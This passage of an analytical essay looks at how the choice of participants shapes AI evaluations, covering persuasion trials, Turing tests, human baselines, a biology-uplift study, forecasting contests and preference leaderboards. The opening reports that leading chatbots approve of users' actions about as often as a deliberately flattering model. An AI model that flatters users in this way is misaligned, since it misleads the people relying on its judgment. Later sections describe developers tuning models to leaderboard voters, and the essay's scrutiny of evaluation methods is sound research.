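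Experience with chatbots could change how people respond to a chatbot's approval or disapproval. The researchers found that leading commercial models approved of users' actions about as often as the flattering model in the experiment did. Regular users might therefore discount approval because they get it all the time, or find disapproval especially jarring because they rarely get it. Someone new to chatbots might take both at face value. A sample of regular users could overstate or understate the effect on the public, and it is hard to guess which, so a second sample of people who rarely use AI would be more informative than another 800 Prolific workers.

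### Turing tests with students and crowdworkers

In a Turing test, a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and then decides which is the person. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) ran the test with 126 psychology students at the University of California, San Diego, and again with 158 Prolific workers. Judges had five minutes to talk to the person and the machine at the same time. The researchers told some models to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. They also included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, to check that judges were paying attention.

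| System | Chosen as the human by students | Chosen as the human by Prolific workers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69.2% | 75.5% | 6.3 points |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45.4% | 64.7% | 19.3 points |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 27.7% | 42.1% | 14.4 points |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26.4% | 47.1% | 20.7 points |
| ELIZA | 18.3% | 27.4% | 9.1 points |
| GPT-4o without persona | 16.7% | 25.4% | 8.7 points |

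Every system fooled the Prolific workers more often than the students, in one case by more than 20 percentage points, but the systems' ranking hardly changed. Only GPT-4.5 and LLaMa, both without personas, swapped places, and their rates among the students were almost equal.

The persona's effect also varied less between the two pools than the success rates themselves did. The persona raised LLaMa's success rate by 19.0 points among students and 17.6 among Prolific workers. For GPT-4.5, the increases were 41.5 and 33.4 points. Both pools show that the persona helps, and they give broadly similar estimates of how much.

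Whether a model passes the Turing test can depend on the participant pool, because passing means reaching a fixed threshold. Jones and Bergen counted a model as passing unless judges chose it as the human significantly less than half the time. With personas, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa passed in both pools. Without them, both passed among Prolific workers but failed among students.

The students were not necessarily better judges. They were trying to recognise fellow students, and Jones and Bergen suggest that they could ask about campus slang or places to have lunch. Prolific workers had less in common with the strangers they talked to. The studies also differed in their human competitors and in the models' instructions, which contained details of psychology courses in one study and of the Prolific payment in the other. The Prolific result is probably more relevant to concerns about fake strangers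 online, and the student result to concerns about fake classmates.

### Participants who have seen it before

The evidence is mixed on whether practice with AI makes people harder to fool. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) found that, on a public website, players who knew more about language models or had played more games were better at detecting AI. But skilled players may simply have kept playing. In the 2025 study, neither knowledge of language models nor frequent chatbot use predicted accuracy in either pool. The number of games completed predicted accuracy among Prolific workers but not among students, and each person judged only four games, which left little room for practice.

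If experience with AI moderates an effect, crowdworkers could be a poor guide to the public. Suppose a chatbot moves regular users' opinions by 6 points and other people's by 12, and regular users make up 80% of the crowdworker pool but 40% of the population. The average effect would be 7.2 points in the pool and 9.6 in the population. As more of the public took up chatbots, the population average would fall towards the pool's. An estimate could therefore become more or less accurate even if the sample stayed the same.

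Crowdworkers are also unusually experienced at taking part in experiments. Coppock notes that people on Mechanical Turk often complete dozens of academic surveys in a week. Coppock and McClellan cite an estimate that a typical laboratory draws on only about 7,300 active Mechanical Turk workers at any one time. People on Lucid reported taking about four surveys a month on average. Practised participants might guess what a study is about and give the answer they think the researcher wants. But Coppock and McClellan also cite several experiments that found little or no sign of this, even when researchers made it obvious which answer they wanted. The replications are also reassuring, because effects among Mechanical Turk's practised workers mostly matched those in national samples.

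Those replications didn't involve persuasive chatbots, and people may become wary after learning that one has tried to manipulate them. The petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues offer a chance to test this. The researchers collected 8,000 responses in 2025 and 9,950 in 2026, but from only 14,779 different people. If nobody took part twice in the same experiment, 3,171 people, about a third of the 2026 participants, had also taken part in the 2025 experiment, after which the researchers told them what it was about.

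The effect on signing was larger in 2026, so repeated participation didn't remove it. But the researchers had also changed the models, the persuasion methods and two of the petitions, which could have hidden a smaller effect on returning participants. Comparing them with new participants would show whether people who have already had one persuasive conversation are harder to persuade in the next.

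## Measurements that depend on human skill

Participants' experience matters even more when a study measures how well people do something. When a model and some people take the same 100-question first-aid test, for example, the researcher wants to know how many questions the people answer correctly. Each question has one correct answer, but the researcher already has the answer key and doesn't need informants to supply it. The score isn't an attitude quantity either, because someone who would put butter on a burn is wrong even if they sincerely believe it works.

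Suppose the model scores 68. Five members of the public score 41, 48, 55, 63 and 72, and five nurses score 70, 76, 82, 88 and 93. The model beats the public's median of 55 but falls short of the nurses' median of 82. If the two groups are combined, the result depends on how many people come from each. The median of all ten people is 71, which puts the model below "human level". If ten more members of the public take the test and get the same spread of scores, the median drops to 63 and the model is above it, even though everyone answered in good faith and nobody changed an answer.

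When a measurement depends on human skill, the mix of careful and careless people in the sample directly changes the result, unlike in the cultural consensus model. Matching the public's mix may matter for some tests, since accuracy at answering questions differed between demographic groups in the POPQUORN dataset. But the public is often the wrong group to match. A health service that wants to replace helpline nurses with a model should compare the model with nurses. If callers would otherwise get no advice, it should compare the model with the callers themselves.

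### Human baselines on benchmarks

Most benchmarks have no human score. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of whether language-model benchmarks measure what they are meant to, found human scores in only 146 of 451 papers. Even when people took part in a study, readers often can't tell how skilled they were. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that papers reported how they recruited annotators for 90.4% of tasks, but the annotators' language proficiency for only 24.0% and their training for 18.7%. Those figures cover all kinds of annotation, because tasks designed to measure human performance were too rare to chart separately. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), a review of how people evaluate long generated texts, also found gaps in reporting, even though it counted any information at all as reporting.

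The choice of participants can change a human baseline by more than ten percentage points. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, native English speakers from Prolific correctly judged what "they" meant in a sentence about 69% of the time. Local students who had expertise in English but spoke it as a second language scored 80.8%. A model that scored 75% would be better than the first group and worse than the second. The researchers wanted to compare models with student assistants, so they concluded that the crowdworkers were probably the wrong control group.

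Asking crowdworkers about their expertise didn't identify the more skilled ones. Those who described themselves as experts in the English language scored 68.5%, and the others scored 69.0%. The researchers suspect that people didn't realise "English language" meant linguistics. Inattention may also explain some of the gap between crowdworkers and students, in which case the baseline partly measures attention. A short qualifying test would probably have identified skilled people more reliably than self-description did.

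*SciPredict* (2026), which tests whether models can predict the results of scientific experiments, has a human baseline chosen more carefully for expertise. Of the people in it, 74.4% had doctorates, and the researchers matched each person's field to the questions. A third were from the United States, 17.9% from Argentina and 15.4% from Britain, which matches no obvious population. That hardly matters here, because giving biology questions to a chemist would have distorted the expert score more than an unrepresentative mix of nationalities.

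*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), by contrast, aims to compare models with the full range of human abilities. It proposes a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school, which still excludes children and adults with less schooling. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) notes that a sample of all ages and states of health would include babies and people with age-related cognitive decline, making "human level" easier for AI to reach. It suggests using human data only to fix a scale, much as people once fixed the length of the metre, and then placing models and different groups of people on it.

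*AwarenessBench* kept its students and engineers in separate groups, but each group had only 12 people, so the averages are imprecise. If scores in a group typically differ from the group's average by 10 points, the margin of error for that average is about 6 points either way.

Recruiting until the average score stabilises doesn't make a sample representative. *PICon* (2026) tests whether chatbots that play a character stay consistent under questioning. For comparison, its researchers interviewed 63 people recruited by snowball sampling, in which participants bring in people they know. They stopped recruiting when the scores stabilised, but the sample leaned towards Korean nationals. Stable scores only suggest that more people from the same networks would have given similar results. If people contradict themselves more in a second language, this baseline could make the chatbots look better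 than they are.

Safety tests usually compare models with experts, because a model that does worse than experts is less likely to be dangerous. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examines three companies' reports on chemical and biological risks. In its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the others.

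One of those comparisons was unfair to the experts, who had to find every correct option on a virology test while Gemini had to pick only one. The format matters a lot, since OpenAI's o1 scored 59% on an easier version and 35% on the harder one, while o3 scored 59% and 44%. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for such tests, therefore asks developers to state how they recruited participants, how many took part, what qualifications and how much time those people had, and what resources they could use.

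A similar mismatch affects the human baseline in Kunilovskaya and colleagues' own study. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the final labels 79.9% of the time, while human annotators matched each other 79.2% of the time. But the annotators had agreed on the final labels after discussion. Gemini matched individual annotators' labels from before that discussion only 74.8% of the time, although it was still about level with people on a score that adjusts for chance agreement.

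### Does AI help people do a task?

In a trial that compares people with and without AI, the participants' general ability affects how both groups perform, but it probably also changes how much AI helps. People who would fail even with AI, or succeed without it, can't show a benefit. Replications of short political persuasion experiments are therefore weak evidence about whether such a trial would give the same result with other people.

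In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory skills that someone could misuse to produce a virus. They recruited 153 people around Boston, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks in a laboratory, four hours a day. The researchers gave 77 randomly chosen participants access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

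The main outcome was completing a sequence of three tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed it. This is weak evidence that AI made no difference, because so few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from about a quarter to 2.6.

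Other results lean towards a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of participants succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They decided on this pooled analysis only after seeing how few people had finished.

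The null result applies to a narrower population than novices in general. Of the participants, 81% were undergraduates and half came from biological fields. All of them could spare 20 hours a week for two months. Most adults know less biology and might have got stuck earlier. Trained biologists might have gained more from AI because, as Hong and colleagues suggest, they can recognise a wrong answer and know what to ask next.

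Hong and colleagues checked whether prior biology experience, reasoning ability or experience with AI changed the benefit in the cell culture task, and found no clear evidence that any of them did. But they had admitted only people with almost no laboratory experience, so their study could show little about how laboratory experience affects the benefit.

A representative sample of adults would arguably be worse than these students for studying misuse. The target population is the few people who might try to make a biological weapon, and nobody can sample them at random. They might work in teams and study at home, which the trial did not allow. They would also have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, which the trial did for its participants. The researchers warn against treating their result as an estimate of worst-case risk. The result comes from educated beginners who worked alone,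 after four hours of training in using AI, with models that are now well over a year old.

### Judging answers that are hard to check

People often have to judge AI answers they can't fully check, such as a long report on a technical subject. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compared experts who knew the exact subject of such reports with experts whose knowledge was less closely related. For each kind of expert, the researchers took the ten questions on which human and AI judges' overall scores differed most. They showed the expert each disagreement, and the expert could keep their own judgment, adopt the AI's or call the difference subjective.

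Experts with more and less specific knowledge kept their own judgment about equally often. When they didn't, the less specialised experts were more likely to adopt the AI's answer, while the more specialised ones were more likely to call the matter subjective. The researchers used only twenty questions, too few to estimate the size of this difference, and had picked them for unusually strong disagreement. They also had no answer key, so the less specialised experts may have been right to change their minds. The AI's reasoning sometimes helped those experts see which fine details were relevant.

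Human agreement with an AI judge could mislead a developer who wants to know how reliable the judge is. People who see the AI's reasoning and can't fault it may agree with it whether or not it is correct, so the judge would appear more accurate when the people checking it are less expert. To find out whether its judgments are correct, the developer needs people who know the exact subject and who answer before seeing the AI's reasoning.

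A developer who wants to know whether human oversight will work needs to test typical overseers with their usual workload, even if better judges are available. Suppose specialists notice 90% of the serious errors in AI-written code, while the engineers who will review it notice 60%. A developer who tested only the specialists would expect 10% of these errors to get through, when the real figure is 40%.

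### Forecasters and bots

In forecasting, the meaning of "human" can vary a lot, because the same kinds of AI system compete against several groups of people. *FutureEval*, a set of contests run by the forecasting website Metaculus, compares bots with the site's ordinary users and with hand-picked professionals (Pros). *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) analyses the spring contest, and Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* covers the summer one. Metaculus also runs the Metaculus Cup, which anyone can enter. *AI forecasting in 2026: What 11 analyses say* reports where one of Metaculus' own bots, based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, placed in the spring Cup.

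| Contest in 2026 | The humans | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FutureEval, spring | Ten Pros, combined into a team | Ahead of the ten best bots by 1.25 points per question, within chance |
| FutureEval, summer | Ten Pros, combined into a team | Ahead by 0.26 points, within chance |
| FutureEval, spring | The same Pros as individuals | Nine of ten beat every bot |
| FutureEval, summer | The same Pros as individuals | Four of ten beat every bot |
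| Metaculus Cup, spring | 1,130 people who entered | Claude bot 33rd, in the top 3% |
| Metaculus Cup, spring | The 54 who forecast on over 75% of questions | Claude bot 33rd, below the median |

The Claude bot is a real example. It scored above the median of all the human participants but below the median of the 54 regulars, who included all 32 people ahead of it. The other 1,076 people may have ranked lower partly because they answered fewer questions, so "top 3% of humans" probably overstates the bot's skill.

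In the spring FutureEval results, nearly every Pro beat every bot, but the Pro and bot teams were almost level. The team comparison measured something different from the individual ranking because it combined each side's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions. The individual ranking used total points, which penalised missed questions. According to Metaculus, a bot called Preseen-Chestnut came 15th after answering 71 of the 99 questions, although its average score was the fifth highest in the top 20.

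The choice of bots also matters. In the summer, the ten best bots were within 0.26 points of the Pros, but a team of all 274 bots was 12.08 points behind. So a selected team of bots has roughly caught up with a selected team of professionals. That is a big change from the second quarter of 2025, when the bots trailed by about 20 points. Because Metaculus picks Pros for their skill, the result also implies that the best bots would beat most of the public.

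Bots have also risen in the open contest. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that they held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup on 20 August. De Neufville works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company that came third in the spring. *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, 2026) reported that bots took the top two places in September. Those bots beat every human who entered, but the entrants were volunteers, so the result doesn't show how the bots would do against any leading forecasters who did not enter.

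ForecastBench compares models with the public and with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In October 2025, leading models were more accurate than the median member of the public but less accurate than superforecasters. GPT-4.5's Brier score (average squared error) was 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the gap had probably closed.

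That comparison has to extrapolate to newer questions because the institute last collected superforecasters' forecasts in 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the result and says models haven't equalled superforecasters in the company's work for clients. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and admits that its sample is small. It also cites the large leads that Metaculus' Pros used to have, which the 2026 contests no longer show. A new round in which models and superforecasters answer the same questions would be better evidence than either side has offered.

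## Rankings of models by human preference

A leaderboard based on people's choices between two chatbots' replies measures the voters' attitudes, so the order of the models can depend on who votes. Unlike forecasts, which can eventually be checked against events, these choices have no correct answer to check them against.

It can also depend on what the voters ask. Suppose a model beats its rival on 70% of programming questions and 45% of all other questions, and these figures are the same for every kind of person. If voters ask about programming 30% of the time, the model wins

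0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 45% = 52.5%

of its contests. If they ask about it 5% of the time, it wins only 46.25% and ranks below its rival. The two sets of voters would judge any given question alike, but someone who saw only the totals could easily conclude that they had different tastes.

The questions on real leaderboards differ at least this much. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) sorted 135,634 votes from Chatbot Arena by topic. The table compares these votes with those in PRISM, a dataset that Kirk and colleagues collected in late 2023, and in HUMAINE, a ranking by Petrova and colleagues.

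| | Chatbot Arena, April to July 2025 | PRISM | HUMAINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | Any visitor to the website | 1,500 English-speaking Prolific workers born in 75 countries | 23,404 Prolific workers in Britain and the United States |
| Models | 53 | 21 | 28 |
| What they asked about | About 30% programming and software | Two thirds of conversations on personal values or controversies | 71.5% requests for information, 2.4% technical assistance |

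### The same people, different questions

PRISM can isolate the effect of the questions because the same people had several kinds of conversation. Kirk and colleagues asked each participant for two conversations on any topic, two on a topic that reflected their values, and two on a topic that people in their community disagreed on. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100.

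Zephyr-7b, a small open model, ranked high in conversations about controversial topics but not in those where people could talk about anything. Claude 2 did the opposite. Since the same people judged both kinds of conversation, the make-up of the pool can't explain the difference.

The choice of participants partly determines which questions models are asked. Kirk and colleagues tested whether traits such as age and religion predicted the topics people raised, after controlling for the type of conversation. About 11% of the links they tested were statistically significant, compared with the 1% expected by chance. Women and non-binary people talked about gender more than men did, older people talked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked about abortion more than people from any other region. A pool of young Americans would therefore test models on different subjects than a representative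 sample would, as well as judge them by different tastes.

### Moving seven places

Some models' rankings in PRISM changed a lot from one region to another. Compared with their places in the overall ranking of 21 models, PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans, Llama-7b seven places lower among people from Asia, and Mistral-7b seven places higher among people from Africa.

Only 60 of the 1,500 participants were born in Asia and 118 in Africa, 91 of those in South Africa. Rankings from small groups are unstable. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 participants at random and ranked the models again, no clear order emerged among the top ten. Each draw of 100 people gave only about 14 comparisons per pair of models, and two equally popular models would split 14 comparisons 9–5 or more unevenly about 42% of the time. Sixty people, the number born in Asia, would give about eight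 comparisons per pair.

The seven-place moves are also the most striking of nearly 200 combinations of model and region, and chance alone would produce some large moves among that many. They are therefore poor evidence that Asians dislike Llama or that Africans like Mistral. To show a regional difference, a researcher would have to draw many random groups of 60 from the whole pool and find that few of them moved Llama as far as the Asian participants did. The four-place drop among 338 Americans is harder to attribute to chance, although Americans also asked about different things.

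### One group chooses for everyone

Kirk and colleagues then simulated a small group picking one model for everybody. They drew people from the American sample, found the model those people rated highest on average, and looked at how the whole sample had rated it. They repeated this many times with groups of 10 to 100 people, and with groups of 100 that contained only men, only white people or only people aged 45 and over.

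Smaller groups more often picked a model that the wider sample liked less. Groups of 100 men also chose worse for the whole sample than mixed groups of 100 did. But groups of 100 white people chose slightly better for the whole sample than mixed groups, and worse for people who weren't white. This may be because the average of a more uniform group varies less at random, which could outweigh the bias when most of the population is white. The skewed panel would then look better on an overall average even though a minority was worse off.

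The experiment can't separate the effect of people's tastes on a ranking from the effect of the subjects they ask about. Men may have picked a different model for either reason. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that their samples are too small to match the population on traits they didn't balance.

They also found that no model was the favourite more than 45% of the time it was shown, and concluded that one model shouldn't be expected to satisfy everyone. That share is higher than it sounds, because people usually chose from four models, and a random choice would give each one 25%. If the other three were equally popular, and each model's chance of being picked was proportional to its appeal, a model picked 45% of the time would beat each rival in about 71% of head-to-head contests. The same person could also favour the model in one conversation and not in the next, so the figure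 doesn't mean that 55% of people preferred something else. It does rule out a model that nearly everyone prefers nearly every time.

### Different people, the same answer

A direct way to isolate the effect of who is judging is to have different people score the same answer to the same question. This happened by accident 40 times in PRISM. On average, the highest and lowest scores for the same answer were 35 points apart. When one person scored two identical answers, the scores differed by only 6 points on average, with a median difference of 1.

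The repeated exchanges seem to show that people disagree far more with each other than with themselves, but most of those exchanges were greetings. Eight people scored a polite offer of help in reply to "hello", and their scores ranged from 21 to 100. They probably used the scale differently, with some treating 50 as a good score and others as a bad one, rather than having different values. Such differences affect a ranking less than an average score, because someone who scores every model harshly can still put them in the same order as everyone else.

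The 6-point figure probably understates how inconsistent people are, since they usually saw the identical answers together on one screen. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* searched PRISM for large inconsistencies and found 44 cases in which one person scored the same answer from the same model 15 to 90 points apart. The search excluded smaller gaps, so it can't show how common such inconsistency is, but it shows that some apparent differences in taste are noise.

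*Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) asked people to rate PRISM conversations whose prompts they hadn't written. When they read the conversations as text, their average scores were within half a point of the original ones. So people don't seem to rate answers to their own prompts systematically higher or lower than others do. But the two groups could have similar averages and still disagree about which answers were best, which is what a ranking depends on.

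### Facts and values

In the survey before the conversations, Kirk and colleagues found that people broadly agreed that answers should be factual, fluent and helpful. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average importance ratings for these qualities were between 86 and 89, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. People disagreed much more about whether a model should reflect their own values. The average rating was 54 and the standard deviation was 26, with answers spread across the scale in roughly a bell curve.

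A skewed pool is therefore riskier for the question about values. By Meng's identity, the same data defect correlation would produce an error about 1.7 times as large. The correlation may be larger too if the traits that bring people to Prolific, such as being young and educated, also affect how they feel about an AI with values.

People who agree that facts matter may still disagree about which model is the most factual. Voters may not know the right answer, and Kirk and colleagues found only weak correlations between what people said was important in the survey and how they later explained their choices. Voters could almost all agree that accuracy matters and still vote for the more confident of two wrong answers.

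### Age divides the voters

HUMAINE has much larger groups than PRISM. Petrova and colleagues recruited 22 groups, defined by age, ethnicity and politics in each country, and collected between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons from each. Because a person could belong to several groups, such as young, Hispanic and Democrat, the researchers fitted one statistical model to all the comparisons. It estimated an overall strength for each AI model, plus an adjustment for each age group, ethnicity and political affiliation. They then used poststratification to weight the results to match the census.

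Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. DeepSeek's V3 was second, with a clear gap on either side. Mistral's Magistral Medium and two versions of xAI's Grok came next and were too close to rank against each other. Many lower-ranked models were also statistically tied. Newer models have since replaced most of these, but the pattern of agreement and disagreement is still informative.

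Age divided the voters most. On average, a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. In the United States, Magistral Medium came first among people aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it came second among young people and tenth among those aged 55 and over. Gemini came first among older people in both countries.

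Chance probably accounts for part of these shifts. Each AI model appeared in roughly 130 to 190 comparisons per group, which gives its win rate a margin of error of 7 to 9 points, enough to reorder models with similar win rates. But the ethnic and political groups were about as large as the age groups, so chance should have moved ranks by similar amounts for all three traits. The larger shifts between age groups are therefore likely to be partly real. This test is rough because the statistical model shrinks differences more for traits with little estimated variation.

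The researchers' analysis of ties shows that estimates become unreliable when groups are too small. Among British voters, the share of ties in one combination of politics and ethnicity differed by 8.5 points from the share predicted from the two traits separately. In the American data, where every combination had at least 170 comparisons, the largest such difference was 2 points. Some British combinations had far fewer comparisons, such as the 26 from Black supporters of Reform UK. If about 11% of votes are ties, an estimate from 26 comparisons will typically be off by about 6 points.

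A real difference between age groups could come from the subjects they discuss rather than from their tastes. Participants chose their own subjects, and in PRISM, older and younger people chose different ones. Magistral could have done well among young people because it was better at the subjects they raised, even if both age groups would have judged any single answer alike. Having both groups rate the same conversations would show whether their tastes differ.

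Either way, a ranking from a young pool could put the wrong model first, as in the earlier example of two groups choosing between two models. Several of the early feedback studies had young pools, and half of PRISM's participants were under 35.

The true difference between generations may be larger than HUMAINE's figures suggest, since older people who take paid tasks online are probably more comfortable with technology than others their age. The census weighting doesn't correct for this, or for education. Petrova and colleagues work for Prolific, which benefits if developers believe that demographic recruiting matters, but they have released their data, so others can check the result.

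People declared a tie in 65% of their verdicts on trust, ethics and safety, compared with only 10% of their verdicts on which model was better overall. Most conversations were about everyday subjects such as health, sport and cooking, which may have given the models little chance to behave badly. Whatever the reason, a more representative pool of people wouldn't make these conversations a good test of safety.

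### People's values and models' answers

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* looked for disagreement about values in everyday requests, such as help with a wedding toast or a trip. Before collecting Community Alignment, its researchers had YouGov survey 15,000 people, 3,000 in each of the same five countries. Each person saw 20 of 60 prompts and chose one of four answers to each. Three answers were hand-picked so that two leaned in opposite directions on some value and one was balanced. The fourth was the ordinary answer of the open model Llama 3.3.

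Most of the prompts concerned one of two scales from research on world values. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular and rational ones. The other runs from "survival" values, such as economic security, to self-expression. The researchers scored each choice as 0, 0.5 or 1 and averaged each person's scores. They also had 21 models answer the same prompts and used GPT-4o to place the answers on the same scales.

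People's averages were spread widely around the middle of both scales in every country. Nearly all of the models' English answers fell on the secular and self-expressive side. The researchers calculated that these answers matched only 41% of human preferences, meaning that 41% of people scored at least as high on both scales as the lowest-scoring model.

That percentage is weaker evidence than it looks, because each person's position depended on few choices. If the prompts were evenly divided between the scales, a participant saw about seven for each. The main analysis left out every choice of Llama's ordinary answer, which Americans picked 61% of the time, so a typical American had about three choices left on each scale. If the lowest-scoring model was at the midpoint, people choosing at random among the other three answers would score at least as high as that model on both scales about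 40% of the time. Much of the spread between people could therefore be due to chance. The researchers could measure how much by checking whether people who chose traditional answers for half of their prompts also chose them for the other half.

Leaving out Llama's answer also makes people look further from the models than they are. Americans picked Llama's answer more than half the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance, and it usually leaned towards secular or self-expressive values. Including it moved people's scores towards self-expression, although many people in every country still leaned the other way.

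The survey is better evidence about differences between countries, because everyone chose from the same pool of questions and answers. People in each country differed in their values, but the mix was similar across countries. For everyday requests, a sample of people from one country may therefore not misrepresent another's values very badly. The popularity of Llama's answer did vary, from 61% in the United States to 35% in India, with Italy at 53%, France at 51% and Brazil at 45%. With 3,000 people in each country, chance can't explain a gap that large. Differences in taste could explain it, but so could the translations, or more people in some countries clicking without reading, which would pull a country's figure towards 25%.

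The models' similarity also limits what rankings can measure, because people can only choose among the answers they see. When a model wrote four answers to the same prompt in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets included a traditional answer and 30% included a survival-oriented one. When the researchers asked for four answers that reflected diverse values, these figures rose to 60% and 53%. If all four answers were secular, even a representative pool's choices would reveal little about whether people prefer religious or secular answers, and a reward model trained on those choices would learn little about it either.

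Community Alignment uses these more varied answers. Its annotators made 233,319 comparisons, two thirds of them in languages other than English, and were told to rely only on their own opinions. The researchers wanted each country's annotators to resemble its users of generative AI, but 69% of the Indian annotators were men, and annotators over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed help by video call. After a second round of recruitment, the researchers put together the balanced subset of 2,215 people, but education remained skewed. Only 9% of the Americans in this subset had no education beyond secondary school.

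### Voters who choose themselves

Chatbot Arena collects votes from whoever chooses to visit the site. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one of them, a tie or "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out some advantages of this design. The site chooses which models to compare and reveals their names only after the vote, so reputation can't sway voters. Many people also judge the same fixed versions over many months. If those people become more demanding, as the paper's title suggests, models will get more "both are bad" votes, but their ranking won't necessarily change.

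Random error is a smaller problem here than in PRISM. In the data that Jung and colleagues analysed, the average model appeared in about 5,100 contests, which gives its win rate a margin of error of about 1.4 points. But the big data paradox still applies, because that margin doesn't cover errors from an unrepresentative pool of voters. The voters are anonymous, so nobody can check their ages or weight their votes by age.

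The French government runs a similar site. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper about it, acknowledges that the site's users tend to be interested in AI already and that publicity through schools and institutions skews the sample further. Many users may also come to test models rather than get something done, and so type shorter and simpler prompts than they would in everyday use.

In Chatbot Arena's voting data, Jung and colleagues found 205 versions of a question about how many times the letter "r" appears in "strawberry", a well-known trap for language models, and more than 1,000 prompts that were only greetings. Voters picked a winner for 79% of the greetings, although the replies were often nearly identical. Greetings make up less than 1% of the votes, and arbitrary choices mostly pull win rates towards 50% without changing the models' order. The large share of programming questions is a more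 serious problem, because it consistently favours models that are good at programming.

A small change in the votes can reorder models that are nearly tied. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that removing a few votes can change which models rank highest on Chatbot Arena and several similar sites. It also cites work showing that a few hundred dishonest votes among 1.7 million could significantly change the top of the ranking.

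Companies can also fit their models to the voters. According to *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), Singh and colleagues found that some developers privately tested many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and published only the best performer. They also found that the site showed commercial models to voters more often than open ones, which gave commercial developers more data. Later votes will correct the error if a company picks a version that got lucky with early votes. But a version picked because it best suits Arena's visitors will keep its advantage, though other people may not like it as much.

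Kirk and colleagues compared the 14 models that appeared in both PRISM and Chatbot Arena, using the same number of contests for each pair. GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM, while small open models such as Zephyr did better. The two datasets differed in their participants, the subjects discussed and people's reasons for taking part. PRISM also told models to keep their answers to 50 words, which may have reduced the stronger models' advantage. The comparison shows that rankings can change from one dataset to another, but it can't show which of these differences changed them.

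### Style and close contests

Voters also respond to how an answer looks. Kirk and colleagues estimated that each extra 100 characters in a PRISM answer was associated with a score about 2.7 points higher, and a refusal with a score about 9 points lower. Answers with line breaks scored about 11 points lower, although including a list offset 7 of those points. Together, the features they tested explained only 6% of the variation in scores.

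Some leaderboards adjust for style. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) describes an earlier study by Li and colleagues that added length and formatting to Chatbot Arena's ranking model. This changed the order, but the study couldn't establish whether style had misled voters or improved the answers. A numbered list, for example, can be padding or the clearest way to explain a recipe. *PRISM-X* (2026), an experiment with personalised models, found that people tended to prefer the conversations they found more engaging.

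An unrepresentative sample of voters distorts the measured effect of style only if their taste differs from the public's. If everyone likes lists equally, the votes will reflect the effect of lists correctly, whether or not lists make answers better. In HUMAINE, Grok 3 ranked second for reasoning but eighth for communication style, which suggests that voters who care more about style than the public does would rank it too low.

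An unrepresentative sample is much less likely to reverse a large gap between models than a small one. When Kirk and colleagues tried different ways of turning scores into a ranking, the top and bottom stayed fairly stable while the middle moved. A model that wins 75% of its contests can lose its lead only if the pool overstates its support by at least 25 points. If 80% of the pool comes from one half of the population, as in the earlier example, support for the model would have to differ between the halves by more than 80 points. A lead of 52% to 48% could disappear with a difference of 7 points.

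The public ranking is little help to a company choosing between two models with a gap that small. If 400 of the company's customers, chosen at random, compared the two on questions they wanted answered, the result would have a margin of error of about 5 points. That might not separate the models either, but it would measure what the company's own customers prefer on the questions they ask.

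## Ratings of harm and offensiveness

Companies use people's ratings of harm to decide what a chatbot should refuse and what a content filter should remove. But some raters may report their own reaction while others apply a policy or guess at public opinion. How much the choice of raters matters therefore depends on the instructions, the content, and how skewed the pool is.

### Comments, emails and a reading test

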